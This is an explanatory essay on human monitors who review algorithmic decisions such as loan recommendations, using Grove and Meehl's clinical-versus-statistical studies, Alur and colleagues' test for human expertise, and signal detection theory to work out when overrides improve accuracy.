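# The human monitor of algorithmic decisions: correcting errors and discrimination without overturning correct decisions

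## What is a human monitor of an algorithm asked to do?

A human monitor of an algorithm is a person who reviews the algorithm's outputs about individual cases and can change them. A loan officer at a bank is a typical example. A scoring program reads an application, estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay, and recommends refusal. The officer sees the recommendation next to the applicant's file and can accept it or override it by approving the loan. The output in this case is a recommendation, but it can also be a score alone or a finished decision. Similar monitors include judges who see a risk score before they decide on bail, recruiters with a ranked list of candidates, welfare caseworkers, and radiologists whose software marks suspicious areas on a scan.

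Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an experiment on how people use this power. In their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, also titled *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the ideal monitor intervenes when the algorithm's decision is erroneous or discriminatory and leaves it alone when it is correct and fair. We can call this selective intervention. The instruction to leave correct decisions alone is easy to forget, because people usually picture the monitor as someone who catches mistakes. But a loan officer who overturns sound refusals costs the bank money and may leave a borrower with a debt he cannot pay.

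An output is wrong if it is inaccurate, unfair or both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses "error" for either problem. Refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it is inaccurate. A program that demands a higher income from women than from men with the same credit record is unfair, even though some of its refusals will be accurate. To judge whether an output is unfair, the monitor also needs a standard of fairness, which somebody has to choose.

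Institutions want a monitor for several reasons, the most obvious being quality control. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, divide this corrective work into fixing errors, fixing bias and adjusting to particular situations. They also list other roles, including protecting the dignity of the person concerned and providing someone to hold accountable. A monitor can also serve as a legal safeguard, since EU data protection law restricts some decisions in which no human takes part. Finally, people seem to accept algorithms more readily when they can adjust the result. Sele and Chugunova's participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time when they could not change its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could.

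A monitor who never changes anything can appear to satisfy most of these wishes, because the monitor's name is on the file, the process looks human, and the people who use the algorithm feel more comfortable with it. Only quality control clearly requires the monitor to tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Which outputs reach the monitor

The loan officer reviews every recommendation before it takes effect. This gives her a chance to catch any error, but it requires a great deal of reading.

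A monitor who reviews flagged outputs sees only some of what the algorithm produces. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a welfare system that checks benefit claims. When a claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared, the system should alert a caseworker and, where necessary, hand the case over. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), describes a hiring tool that instead picks out the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, which leaves the monitor with far fewer files to review.

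They also describe a more formal version, in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. The system decides by itself if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Deferral is the general name for a rule that has the system pass selected cases to a person and decide the rest.

When review happens on appeal, the people affected by the decisions choose which ones a human monitor reviews. In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Facebook and Instagram, restored a post that the company's partly automated system had removed.

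The choice among these arrangements limits both the errors a monitor can correct and the correct outputs she can overturn, because she can change only the outputs that reach her. A wrong output that nobody flags stands, however skilled she is. Appeals also miss some kinds of error, since a rejected applicant may contest a refusal, but hardly anyone contests a loan that the bank should not have given him. Some people, as the EDPS points out, do not know that an algorithm decided about them, so they are unlikely to question its part in the decision.

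Agencies with very large caseloads sometimes have staff check a sample of decisions instead, after the decisions have taken effect. This can show how often a system makes mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent harm to the people in the sample, and errors in the other cases may go unnoticed.

### The results of a review

Suppose the program recommends refusing a loan. The recommendation is correct or wrong, and the officer keeps it or overrides it, which gives four possible results. If there are more than two possible decisions, for instance because the bank could also offer a smaller loan, a fifth result is that the officer replaces a wrong recommendation with another wrong decision.

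| The output | What the monitor does | Result | Example, where the program recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Keeps it | Correct output kept | The officer refuses an applicant who would have defaulted |
| Wrong | Replaces it with the right decision | Wrong output corrected | The officer approves an applicant who goes on to repay |
| Wrong | Keeps it | Missed error | The officer refuses an applicant who would have repaid |
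| Correct | Replaces it with a wrong decision | Harmful override | The officer approves an applicant who then defaults |
| Wrong | Replaces it with another wrong decision | One error replaced by another | The officer approves the full sum, where the applicant could afford only half |

In the last row, the officer has noticed a real error but failed to correct it. The same can happen wherever a system sorts people into several groups. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that put job seekers into one of three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisors could change the category, so an advisor could correctly judge that a client was in the wrong one but move her to another wrong one.

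When the output is a number, accuracy depends on how far the final figure is from the truth, so an override can help without being exactly right. Researchers often describe people's behaviour by the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the advice. A loan officer who first puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the program's estimate of 30% and settles on 15% has moved a quarter of the way. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to move that far.

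*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance leads to missed errors, and under-reliance to harmful overrides. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, is a common source of over-reliance. Its counterpart is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms the available alternative.

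Suppose the program wrongly recommends refusing an applicant whom the officer would have refused anyway. The older way of counting scores this as over-reliance, even though the advice did not change her decision. A newer one, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the papers, includes only cases where the person's own first judgement differed from the advice. For this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 papers answer first, then see the advice, then decide again. A bank that wanted to know whether its officers rely too heavily on the program would have to do something similar, because it could not tell from the final decisions alone.

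Studies also need to separate results by whether the output was correct, because when most advice is correct, people can improve their overall score just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations attached to AI advice raised the share of trials where participants relied on the advice appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no clear evidence that explanations made participants more selective about when to intervene. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right.

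### The rubber stamp and the fresh decision

A monitor can fall short of the ideal by doing too little or by redoing the whole job. In a hypothetical example, a program recommends approving or rejecting each of 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. An officer who accepts every recommendation keeps the 900 correct ones and misses all 100 errors.

Her colleague ignores the recommendations and decides each file afresh. He is right 80% of the time, whether or not the program was right. He corrects 80 of the program's 100 errors and repeats the other 20, but he also turns 180 correct outputs into wrong decisions. The bank ends up with 200 wrong decisions, whereas approving every recommendation would have left it with 100. Deciding afresh would have been an improvement if he had been more accurate than the program.

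The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which a person formally decides but the system's recommendation steers the decision. This is hard to detect from outside. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers who barely reviewed the recommendations could produce that figure, but so could ideal monitors who changed exactly the 5% that were wrong.

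Deciding every case afresh is also difficult in practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often still went through every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt more positive about approaches that directed their attention to specific things, such as borderline cases or points that the system was likely to award unjustly given its known weaknesses.

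How much to ask of a monitor is partly a choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three increasingly demanding standards, which can be illustrated with its example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans. The lowest is handover, where the radiologist takes over when the software fails or meets a scan beyond its competence. The next is error detection, where the software appears to be working and the radiologist has to notice that it has missed a bleed. The highest is synergy, where she intervenes on the wrong outputs and trusts the sound ones well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Selective intervention belongs at this highest level because it is judged by the errors the monitor introduces as well as those she removes.

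### What the monitor needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a monitor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a difference to the outcome. A member of an admissions committee who can disregard an AI tool's recommendation has this power; a factory worker with a broken stop button does not.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see what needs doing and when. A physician with long experience of a disease is more likely to notice when a system diagnoses it wrongly.
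- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that her mind inevitably wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly. A racist who monitors university admissions, and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, fails on this count alone.

It is not always clear from a job description whether these conditions hold. The Polish advisors formally had authority to override, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it, and that advisors had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to step in. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients based on automated income matching, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Many processed them without proper review, under targets that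 rewarded volume over accuracy. Intentions can also conflict even without bad management. Sterz and colleagues imagine an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An advisor whose manager forbids overrides would therefore not be responsible for a wrong category, because she could not change it. This matters for accountability, since an institution can easily put a monitor's name on a decision without giving her any power over it. The EDPS warns against using monitors as scapegoats in this way when a system fails.

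These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. They define oversight in terms of averting risks, so their definition applies more directly to missed errors than to harmful overrides. A loan officer with full authority, a clear head and good intentions could still overturn many sound refusals. To avoid this, she needs a demanding form of epistemic access. She has to recognise both the refusals that are wrong and those that look harsh but are right.

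## How can a monitor know that an output is wrong?

A loan officer may override a program's recommendation because she has found a mistyped income or because she thinks the bank is too cautious. She needs different evidence for each reason. People use the word "error" for at least five different problems, and some are much easier to see than others when the monitor has to decide.

### Five kinds of error

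The simplest kind of error is a wrong input. If an applicant earns €2,800 a month but somebody typed €1,800, the program calculates the risk from the wrong income. A monitor can catch this if she sees the inputs as well as the score and can compare them with something, such as a payslip. If she sees only the score, she has little reason to suspect an error.

The program may also lack a relevant fact. For example, the applicant may have just signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the application form has no box for that. The officer can learn about it from a letter in the file or by talking to him. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the term "private information" for facts that the human decision-maker has and the algorithm lacks. The officer must also judge how much such a fact changes the risk.

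A badly estimated risk is harder to spot. The inputs are right and nothing important is missing, but the program gives the facts the wrong weight. Suppose it estimates a 20% risk of default for a certain type of self-employed applicant, when 35% of such people default. The officer can't see this error in an individual file. To confirm a suspicion, she would need the outcomes of many similar loans, which the bank's analysts may have but she probably does not.

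Sometimes the program predicts the wrong quantity. A court may care about crime while its program predicts rearrest, but police never arrest some people who commit crimes and arrest others who have committed none. A hospital program may predict the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill she is, and so give a low score to a sick woman who rarely gets to see a doctor. The monitor can learn what the program predicts from its documentation. Knowing which patients it misjudges is harder, although a doctor who examines a very ill patient with a low score has a good clue. Whether the quantity is wrong also depends on the decision. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study must try to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, so rearrest is part of their target.

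Finally, the monitor may disagree with the cut-off. For example, the program estimates that an applicant has an 18% risk of default, the bank refuses anyone above 15%, and the loan officer would lend to people up to 25%. She can see the disagreement at once if her screen shows the score and the cut-off. But she accepts the prediction and disagrees only with how much risk the bank takes, which is usually somebody else's decision.

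Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases fixed to separate a disagreement about how many defendants to release from a disagreement about the predictions. Suppose an algorithm would release 70 of 100 defendants and a judge releases 80. If she only wants to release more people, she adds the next ten in the algorithm's order of risk, so her 80 have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm's 80 least risky defendants. If she disagrees with the predictions, she releases a different 80, whose misconduct rate will be lower if she predicts better than the algorithm and higher if she predicts worse. Researchers have to estimate part of this comparison, since nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released.

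### Why a bad outcome does not prove the prediction wrong

Suppose the program correctly estimates that each of 100 applicants has a 20% risk of default. If the bank lends to all of them, about 20 will default, as predicted. An officer who reviewed those 20 files afterwards might wrongly conclude that the program had missed something each time. A single repayment doesn't prove the estimate right either, because it is also compatible with a risk of 5% or 50%.

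A monitor needs many cases to show that an estimate is wrong. Even if an estimate of 20% is correct, the number of defaults among 100 borrowers will usually fall between about 12 and 28. An officer who handles only 20 such loans a year should expect four defaults if the true risk is 20% and seven if it is 35%. But even at a true risk of 20%, she would see seven or more by chance in about 9% of years, so one bad year is fairly weak evidence that the estimate is wrong.

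We can still count an approval as wrong when the borrower defaults, which is a convenient way to evaluate many decisions. But we should not expect a monitor to bring that count to zero. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 20 of them will default. A monitor who knows only the score cannot tell which 20, and refusing all 100 would also turn away the 80 who will repay.

The monitor could do better if she knew more about the 100 borrowers for whom the program predicted a 20% risk of default. Suppose ten of them have just lost their jobs, and six of those ten will default. Among the other 90, 14 will default, or about 16%. The 20% was correct for the whole group given the information the program had, but a monitor who knows about the job losses can correctly put the risk for those ten at 60%.

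In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) use Meehl's own chance of dying within a year to show how a probability depends on the facts considered. An insurer would start with the figure for white men aged 75 and raise it for his damaged heart valve. The insurer would then lower it because he walks five miles a day and has quit smoking, and raise it again for a thickened heart muscle. Each figure is a correct frequency for the group of people it describes, which statisticians call the reference class. So a monitor who knows a relevant fact that the algorithm lacked can have good grounds for an override, even when the algorithm made the best possible use of its information.

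### Using the same facts better, or having other facts

The monitor can therefore improve on the algorithm only by using the same information better than it does or by drawing on private information that it lacks.

People don't have a good record of using the same facts better than an algorithm does. Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies, covering matters such as diagnosis, parole violations, success in training and bankruptcy. The studies compared "clinical" prediction, where a person weighs the facts in their head, with "mechanical" prediction by a formula, table or computer program. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. People do worse partly because they give the facts poor weights and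 apply those weights inconsistently from one case to the next.

In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, but the extra information often did not make them more accurate than the formula. In Sarbin's 1943 study of 162 freshmen at Minnesota, for example, a clerk predicted each student's grades by putting two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation. Counselors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview with the student. According to the excerpts from Meehl's 1954 book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the counselors' predictions correlated with women's grades about as well as the clerk's did (0.69 against 0.70), and less well with men's (0.35 against 0.45). In 1954 Meehl attributed the difference to chance, but he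 and Grove later called the gap for men significant.

### The broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people override a formula comes from Meehl. As Grove and Meehl retell it, a sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so sticking with 84% would be absurd.

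The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including. But there are many such rare facts, and a sizable number of cases may involve at least one of them. A monitor who noticed these facts would supply information that the algorithm lacks.

The reply is that people see too many broken legs. Grove and Meehl argue this from their 136 studies, and the reasoning is easiest to follow for yes-or-no predictions:

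1. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often.
2. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the cases where they disagree, and in each of those one is right and the other is wrong.
3. If clinicians were right in most of the disagreements, they would be more accurate overall.
4. The studies show that they generally are not, so their departures from the formula tend to be wrong.

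Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree on 200 out of 1,000 cases. A clinician who is right in 120 of the 200 makes 40 more correct predictions than the formula, and one who is right in only 80 makes 40 fewer. By the same arithmetic, the clinicians were right in about half of the disagreements in the 64 studies where accuracy was about equal, so the conclusion is slightly too strong for those studies.

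Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians tend to think of the cases where they could have prevented a formula's mistake, and to neglect those where the same habit of overriding the formula would have introduced one.

The hip cast is also an unusually easy case, because anyone can see it and everyone knows that it will keep the professor at home. But an officer who finds an applicant unusually determined may be wrong about his character, and even if she is right, she probably doesn't know how much less often determined people default. The signed job contract is somewhere in between, since she can check that it exists but has to guess how much it changes the risk.

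Grove and Meehl also point out a gap in their own argument. Clinicians sometimes disagree with the formula because they have noticed a special fact, and sometimes only because they weigh the ordinary facts badly. The bad weighing could be common enough to hide a smaller number of good overrides. Telling clinicians to ignore special facts would then make them less accurate, because they would lose the good overrides and still weigh the ordinary facts badly. If research confirmed this, Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians that the formula usually does better and that they should override it only in clear-cut cases. In 1996 they knew of no study of this question.

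*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of an older study by Melton of 14 counselors and 543 freshmen, in which the counselors knew the formula's prediction. Their predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the result was only of borderline significance, so their changes to its output seem to have done slightly more harm than good. But counselors who predicted poorly by themselves did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula.

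It probably matters a great deal which private information, meaning information the algorithm does not use, a monitor relies on. Angelova and colleagues asked bail judges to rank the factors behind their decisions to impose monetary bail. Judges whose overrides were more accurate than the algorithm put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The algorithm used none of these factors, but only some of them seem to have helped the judges. The rankings are self-reported, so they are suggestive at best.

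### Testing whether a person adds anything

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a way to test whether a monitor has information that the algorithm lacks, so an institution doesn't have to take her word for it.

Their starting point is a pair of patients with identical X-rays. A program that receives only the X-ray has to give both patients the same prediction. If a physician can tell which of them is ill, and does so more often than chance across many such pairs, she must have information that the image does not contain. Real X-rays are hardly ever identical, so the test uses groups of cases that the available algorithms cannot usefully tell apart. It works like this:

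1. Choose a class of models, for example all the programs that a hospital could realistically use.
2. Sort the cases into groups within which none of these models can predict the outcome to any significant degree. Formally, |Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group for every model f, where f(X) is the model's prediction and Y is the outcome. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two rise and fall together, and α is a small number.
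3. Within each group, compare the person's predictions with the outcomes. If the two are clearly related, the person contributes something that no model in the class can fully supply.
4. Where there is such a relation, fit a simple equation that turns the person's prediction into a new estimate. Where there is none, the equation gives her prediction a weight of zero.

Return to the 100 applicants whom every available program puts at 20%. Before the bank lends to them, an officer marks 25 as bad risks. If her marks are worthless, we should expect about five of the 25 to default, the same 20% as everywhere else. Suppose the results are as follows:

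| | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the officer | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| Not marked | 75 | 9 | 12% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If she were marking at random, she would catch 11 or more of the defaulters only about once in 800 attempts, so she has very probably seen something that the programs missed.

We can also measure how much her marks improve the predictions by squaring the gap between each applicant's estimated probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), then averaging over the 100 applicants. This error is 0.16 if everyone is given 20%, and about 0.141 if the marked applicants are given 44% and the rest 12%. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement must be at least four times the squared covariance between the person's predictions and the outcomes, minus a small allowance of 2α. Here the covariance is 0.06 and α is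 zero, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.0144. The actual improvement is 0.0192.

Still, 14 of the 25 applicants she marked repaid, a default rate of 44%. The bank should refuse people like them if its cut-off is a 30% risk of default, but not if it is 50%. Her marks are equally informative in both cases.

### What the test found

Alur and colleagues tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight of the best programs from a public competition. The task was to recognise atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists were about as accurate as the programs over the whole set. But for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, all eight programs gave a positive diagnosis. Their answers therefore could not separate the patients in this group who had atelectasis from those who did not, whereas the radiologists could do so to some extent. A hospital could identify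 this group in advance by looking for patients on whom the programs agree.

The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. This allows us to work out what would have happened if each radiologist's verdict had simply replaced the programs' answer:

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected | Real cases wrongly cleared | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | +1 |
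| Second | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third | 8 | 7 | +1 |

All three had useful information, but letting them override freely would have left the number of correct answers almost unchanged or reduced it. Their verdicts are more useful as evidence than as overrides. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance that the patient had one fell from 72% to 49%. That drop is far too small to justify sending the patient home, but it might justify another look.

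The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the programs did, so their advantage must have come from reading the same image differently. People can therefore sometimes use the same information in ways that a given set of programs cannot. However, the study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so habits that radiologists share may have made the three look better than they were. The pattern also appeared for two of four other conditions, and there was too little data on the other two to tell.

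In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm made the same prediction from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. But among photographs that the algorithm scored alike, the participants' guesses still helped to predict which groups had succeeded, so people who are less accurate than an algorithm overall can still have useful information that its score doesn't capture.

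*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) found the same combination among emergency-room physicians, whom it compared with a standard risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians have an obvious source of private information because they can examine the patient. The paper treats passing such a test as necessary for a person and an algorithm to do better together than either does alone. Passing is not sufficient, because someone still has to find a way to use what the person knows.

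The test needs a record of the person's predictions and of what happened afterwards. It can therefore show that an officer's judgement is informative for a certain type of applicant, but not whether she is right about a particular applicant. Alur and colleagues also limit their analysis to predictions that don't influence the outcome. A diagnosis doesn't change whether the lung has already collapsed, but a bank that refuses an applicant a loan never finds out whether he would have repaid it.

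## How accurate must overrides be to improve the decisions?

The radiologists in Alur and colleagues' study noticed things that the programs missed, but letting the radiologists override the programs freely would have left the number of correct answers about the same or lower. The main reason is that when an algorithm is usually right, a monitor has many more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

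### The break-even condition

Take decisions with only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. Overriding a wrong output then always gives the right decision, and overriding a correct one always gives a wrong decision. Three numbers determine the result:

- e is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- h is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor overrides.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the monitor overrides.

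Without a monitor, accuracy is 1 − e. Her overrides of wrong outputs add he, and her overrides of correct outputs take away f(1 − e). Accuracy therefore becomes

1 − e + he − f(1 − e).

This is higher than 1 − e only if he is larger than f(1 − e), or in other words if

h/f > (1 − e)/e.

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If a program is wrong in 10% of cases, it produces nine correct outputs for each error, so the monitor must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

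Suppose such a program makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. A loan officer overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. She corrects 60 errors but overturns 90 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. She is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to improve accuracy.

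The requirement gets stricter as the algorithm improves:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Ratio h/f needed to break even | Share of correct outputs at which a monitor who overrides 60% of the wrong ones breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

In other words, more than half of the overrides must be right. This is Grove and Meehl's argument about disagreements again. Only 60 of the officer's 150 overrides, or 40%, were right.

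In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all judgments and wrong advice in 9.7%, which is about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, but they needed to be more than 3 times as likely to improve on the AI's accuracy. Their own accuracy was about 64%, so they would have done better to accept all the advice. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but the study excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have done better.

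If there are more than two possible decisions, the monitor also has to choose the right replacement. Suppose the officer finds 60 wrong outputs but replaces only 42 of them with the right decision. The other 18 remain wrong, so she causes a net loss of 48 correct decisions instead of 30.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy treats a missed error and a harmful override as equally bad, which they often are not. Let M be the cost of a missed error and K the cost of a harmful override, each compared with making the right decision. The monitor now reduces the total cost only if

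h/f > (1 − e)/e × K/M.

Suppose a missed error costs ten units and a harmful override costs one. If the bank accepts every recommendation, the 100 missed errors cost 1,000 units. With the same officer as before, 40 missed errors cost 400 units and 90 harmful overrides cost 90, for a total of 490. She cuts the cost by about half, even though she lowers accuracy. She reduces the total cost whenever a missed error costs more than one and a half times as much as a harmful override.

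At a cost ratio of ten, the required h/f is only 0.9. Because this is below 1, even a monitor who overrode at random would reduce the cost, and reversing every recommendation would lower it from 1,000 units to 900. An institution in this position should probably change the algorithm's cut-off before considering monitors.

The harm done by a missed error or a wrong override also depends on the software's output. If software wrongly clears a head scan and the radiologist accepts the result, a bleed goes undetected, whereas overriding a correct clearance may only lead to an unnecessary second look. When the software reports a bleed, accepting a wrong report means acting on a false alarm, but overriding a correct one sends home a patient who is bleeding. The radiologist should therefore override a clearance on much weaker evidence than a reported bleed. Lending has the same asymmetry, because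 a bank usually loses more when a borrower defaults than when it turns away someone who would have repaid. The applicant may weigh these outcomes differently, so someone has to decide whose losses to count.

### Discernment and threshold

The officer overrode too many correct recommendations, but we can't tell from h and f alone whether she is bad at spotting errors or too quick to act on a suspicion. Signal detection theory separates the two. It describes how people or instruments pick out a signal from noise, as when a radar operator decides whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft.

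In this setting, the theory assumes that each recommendation makes the officer suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows one normal distribution (a bell curve) for correct recommendations and another, with the same spread, for wrong ones.

Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the officer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold is the degree of suspicion above which she overrides. Lowering it makes her override more outputs, both wrong and correct, without changing her discernment.

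We can calculate d′ from the two override shares:

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The officer's shares of 60% and 10% give 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Given one wrong and one correct recommendation, someone with this discernment would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time. That seems quite good for a person reading loan files.

The problem is her threshold, which lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average suspicion for correct recommendations. Because wrong recommendations are rare, a recommendation that only just reaches this threshold still has about an 80% chance of being correct, yet she overrides it.

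If both mistakes cost the same, she should override only when a recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. The best threshold is then

d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the officer this is about 2.20. She would now override about 25% of the wrong recommendations and 1.4% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she would correct about 25 and spoil about 13, and accuracy would rise to about 91.3%. The same person, with the same ability to spot errors, goes from making the bank's decisions worse to making them slightly better, mainly by leaving alone more than 100 recommendations that she would previously have changed.

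This threshold makes the best use of her judgment, but it still leaves three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. An outsider who reviews the wrongly refused applications will find many refusals that she doubted but let stand. Each will look like a failure of oversight, even though acting on doubts of that strength would have done more harm than good.

Now suppose the program is wrong in only 2% of cases. At her original threshold, the officer would correct 12 errors in 1,000 recommendations but overturn 98 correct ones, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 89.4%. The best threshold rises to about 3.30, where she overrides only about 12 recommendations in 10,000. Just under eight of those overrides are right and just under five are wrong, a net gain of about three correct decisions. She should almost never intervene, and the number of errors she removes would hardly justify her salary. To override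 60% of the errors and break even, she would need a d′ of about 2.5.

When a missed error costs ten times as much, she should override any output that has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. The formula for the threshold still works if we multiply (1 − e)/e by K/M, which is one-tenth here. The following table shows the best that an officer with a d′ of 1.53 can do in each case:

| Error rate | Cost of a missed error | Wrong outputs she overrides | Correct outputs she overrides | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy afterwards |
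|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same as a harmful override | 25% | 1.4% | 25 | 13 | 91.3% |
| 10% | Ten times as high | 80% | 24% | 80 | 218 | 76.2% |
| 2% | Same as a harmful override | 3.9% | 0.05% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 98.03% |
| 2% | Ten times as high | 39% | 3.6% | 8 | 35 | 95.3% |

In the second row, accuracy drops by almost 14 percentage points, yet the total cost falls from 1,000 units to about 420. An institution therefore has to tell its monitors how bad each kind of mistake is. If it only tells them to "correct errors", they have to guess where to set the threshold.

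The used-car participants' problem was instead low discernment. Their pooled override shares imply a d′ of only about 0.3, and at that level the best threshold is so high that they should almost never have overridden the advice. The displays in the experiment mainly moved the threshold. Participants who saw only the overall advice overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. Those who saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each, overrode 35% and 23%. They were more accurate (66.9% compared with 61.8%), but their d′ was only slightly higher (0.38 compared with 0.31).

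### How much depends on the bell curves

At an error rate of 2%, the advice to almost never intervene depends heavily on assuming two bell curves with equal spread. Under that assumption, the officer hardly ever sees a recommendation so suspicious that it is probably wrong.

But real errors may not look like this. A mistyped income is glaring when the payslip is next to it, whereas a badly estimated risk may look exactly like a correct one. Suppose a quarter of the errors are glaring, no correct recommendation looks that bad, and the officer cannot detect the other errors at all. She can then override only the glaring ones. With 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, she corrects five and spoils none, which raises accuracy from 98% to 98.5%. This gain is much larger than in the standard model, even though she misses most errors. Meehl's broken leg is an example of a glaring error. Whether a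 very accurate algorithm is worth monitoring may depend mostly on how many of its remaining errors are glaring.

The calculations also assume that the officer applies the same discernment and threshold to every file, and that her discernment doesn't decline when errors become rare. The second assumption is probably too generous, since people tend to overlook errors they rarely encounter.

### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

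Langer and colleagues proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight in general. They use the theory's usual terms, "sensitivity" for discernment and "response bias" for the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. They consider the theory straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs, because an output is either accurate or not, at least once the facts are known. Their main contribution is to extend the theory to unfair outputs.

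Neither h nor f has any meaning until somebody has sorted the outputs into fair and unfair ones. Suppose a program refuses a woman with an irregular work history, and the officer overrides the refusal as unfair. Under one possible standard, a refusal is unfair if the program would have approved a man with the same file. If it would have refused him too, the refusal was fair by this standard and the override counts as a mistake. Another standard might treat a penalty for career breaks as unfair in itself, because women take more of them. By that standard, the officer has found an error. The same overrides could therefore make the officer's discernment look poor or excellent, depending on the standard.

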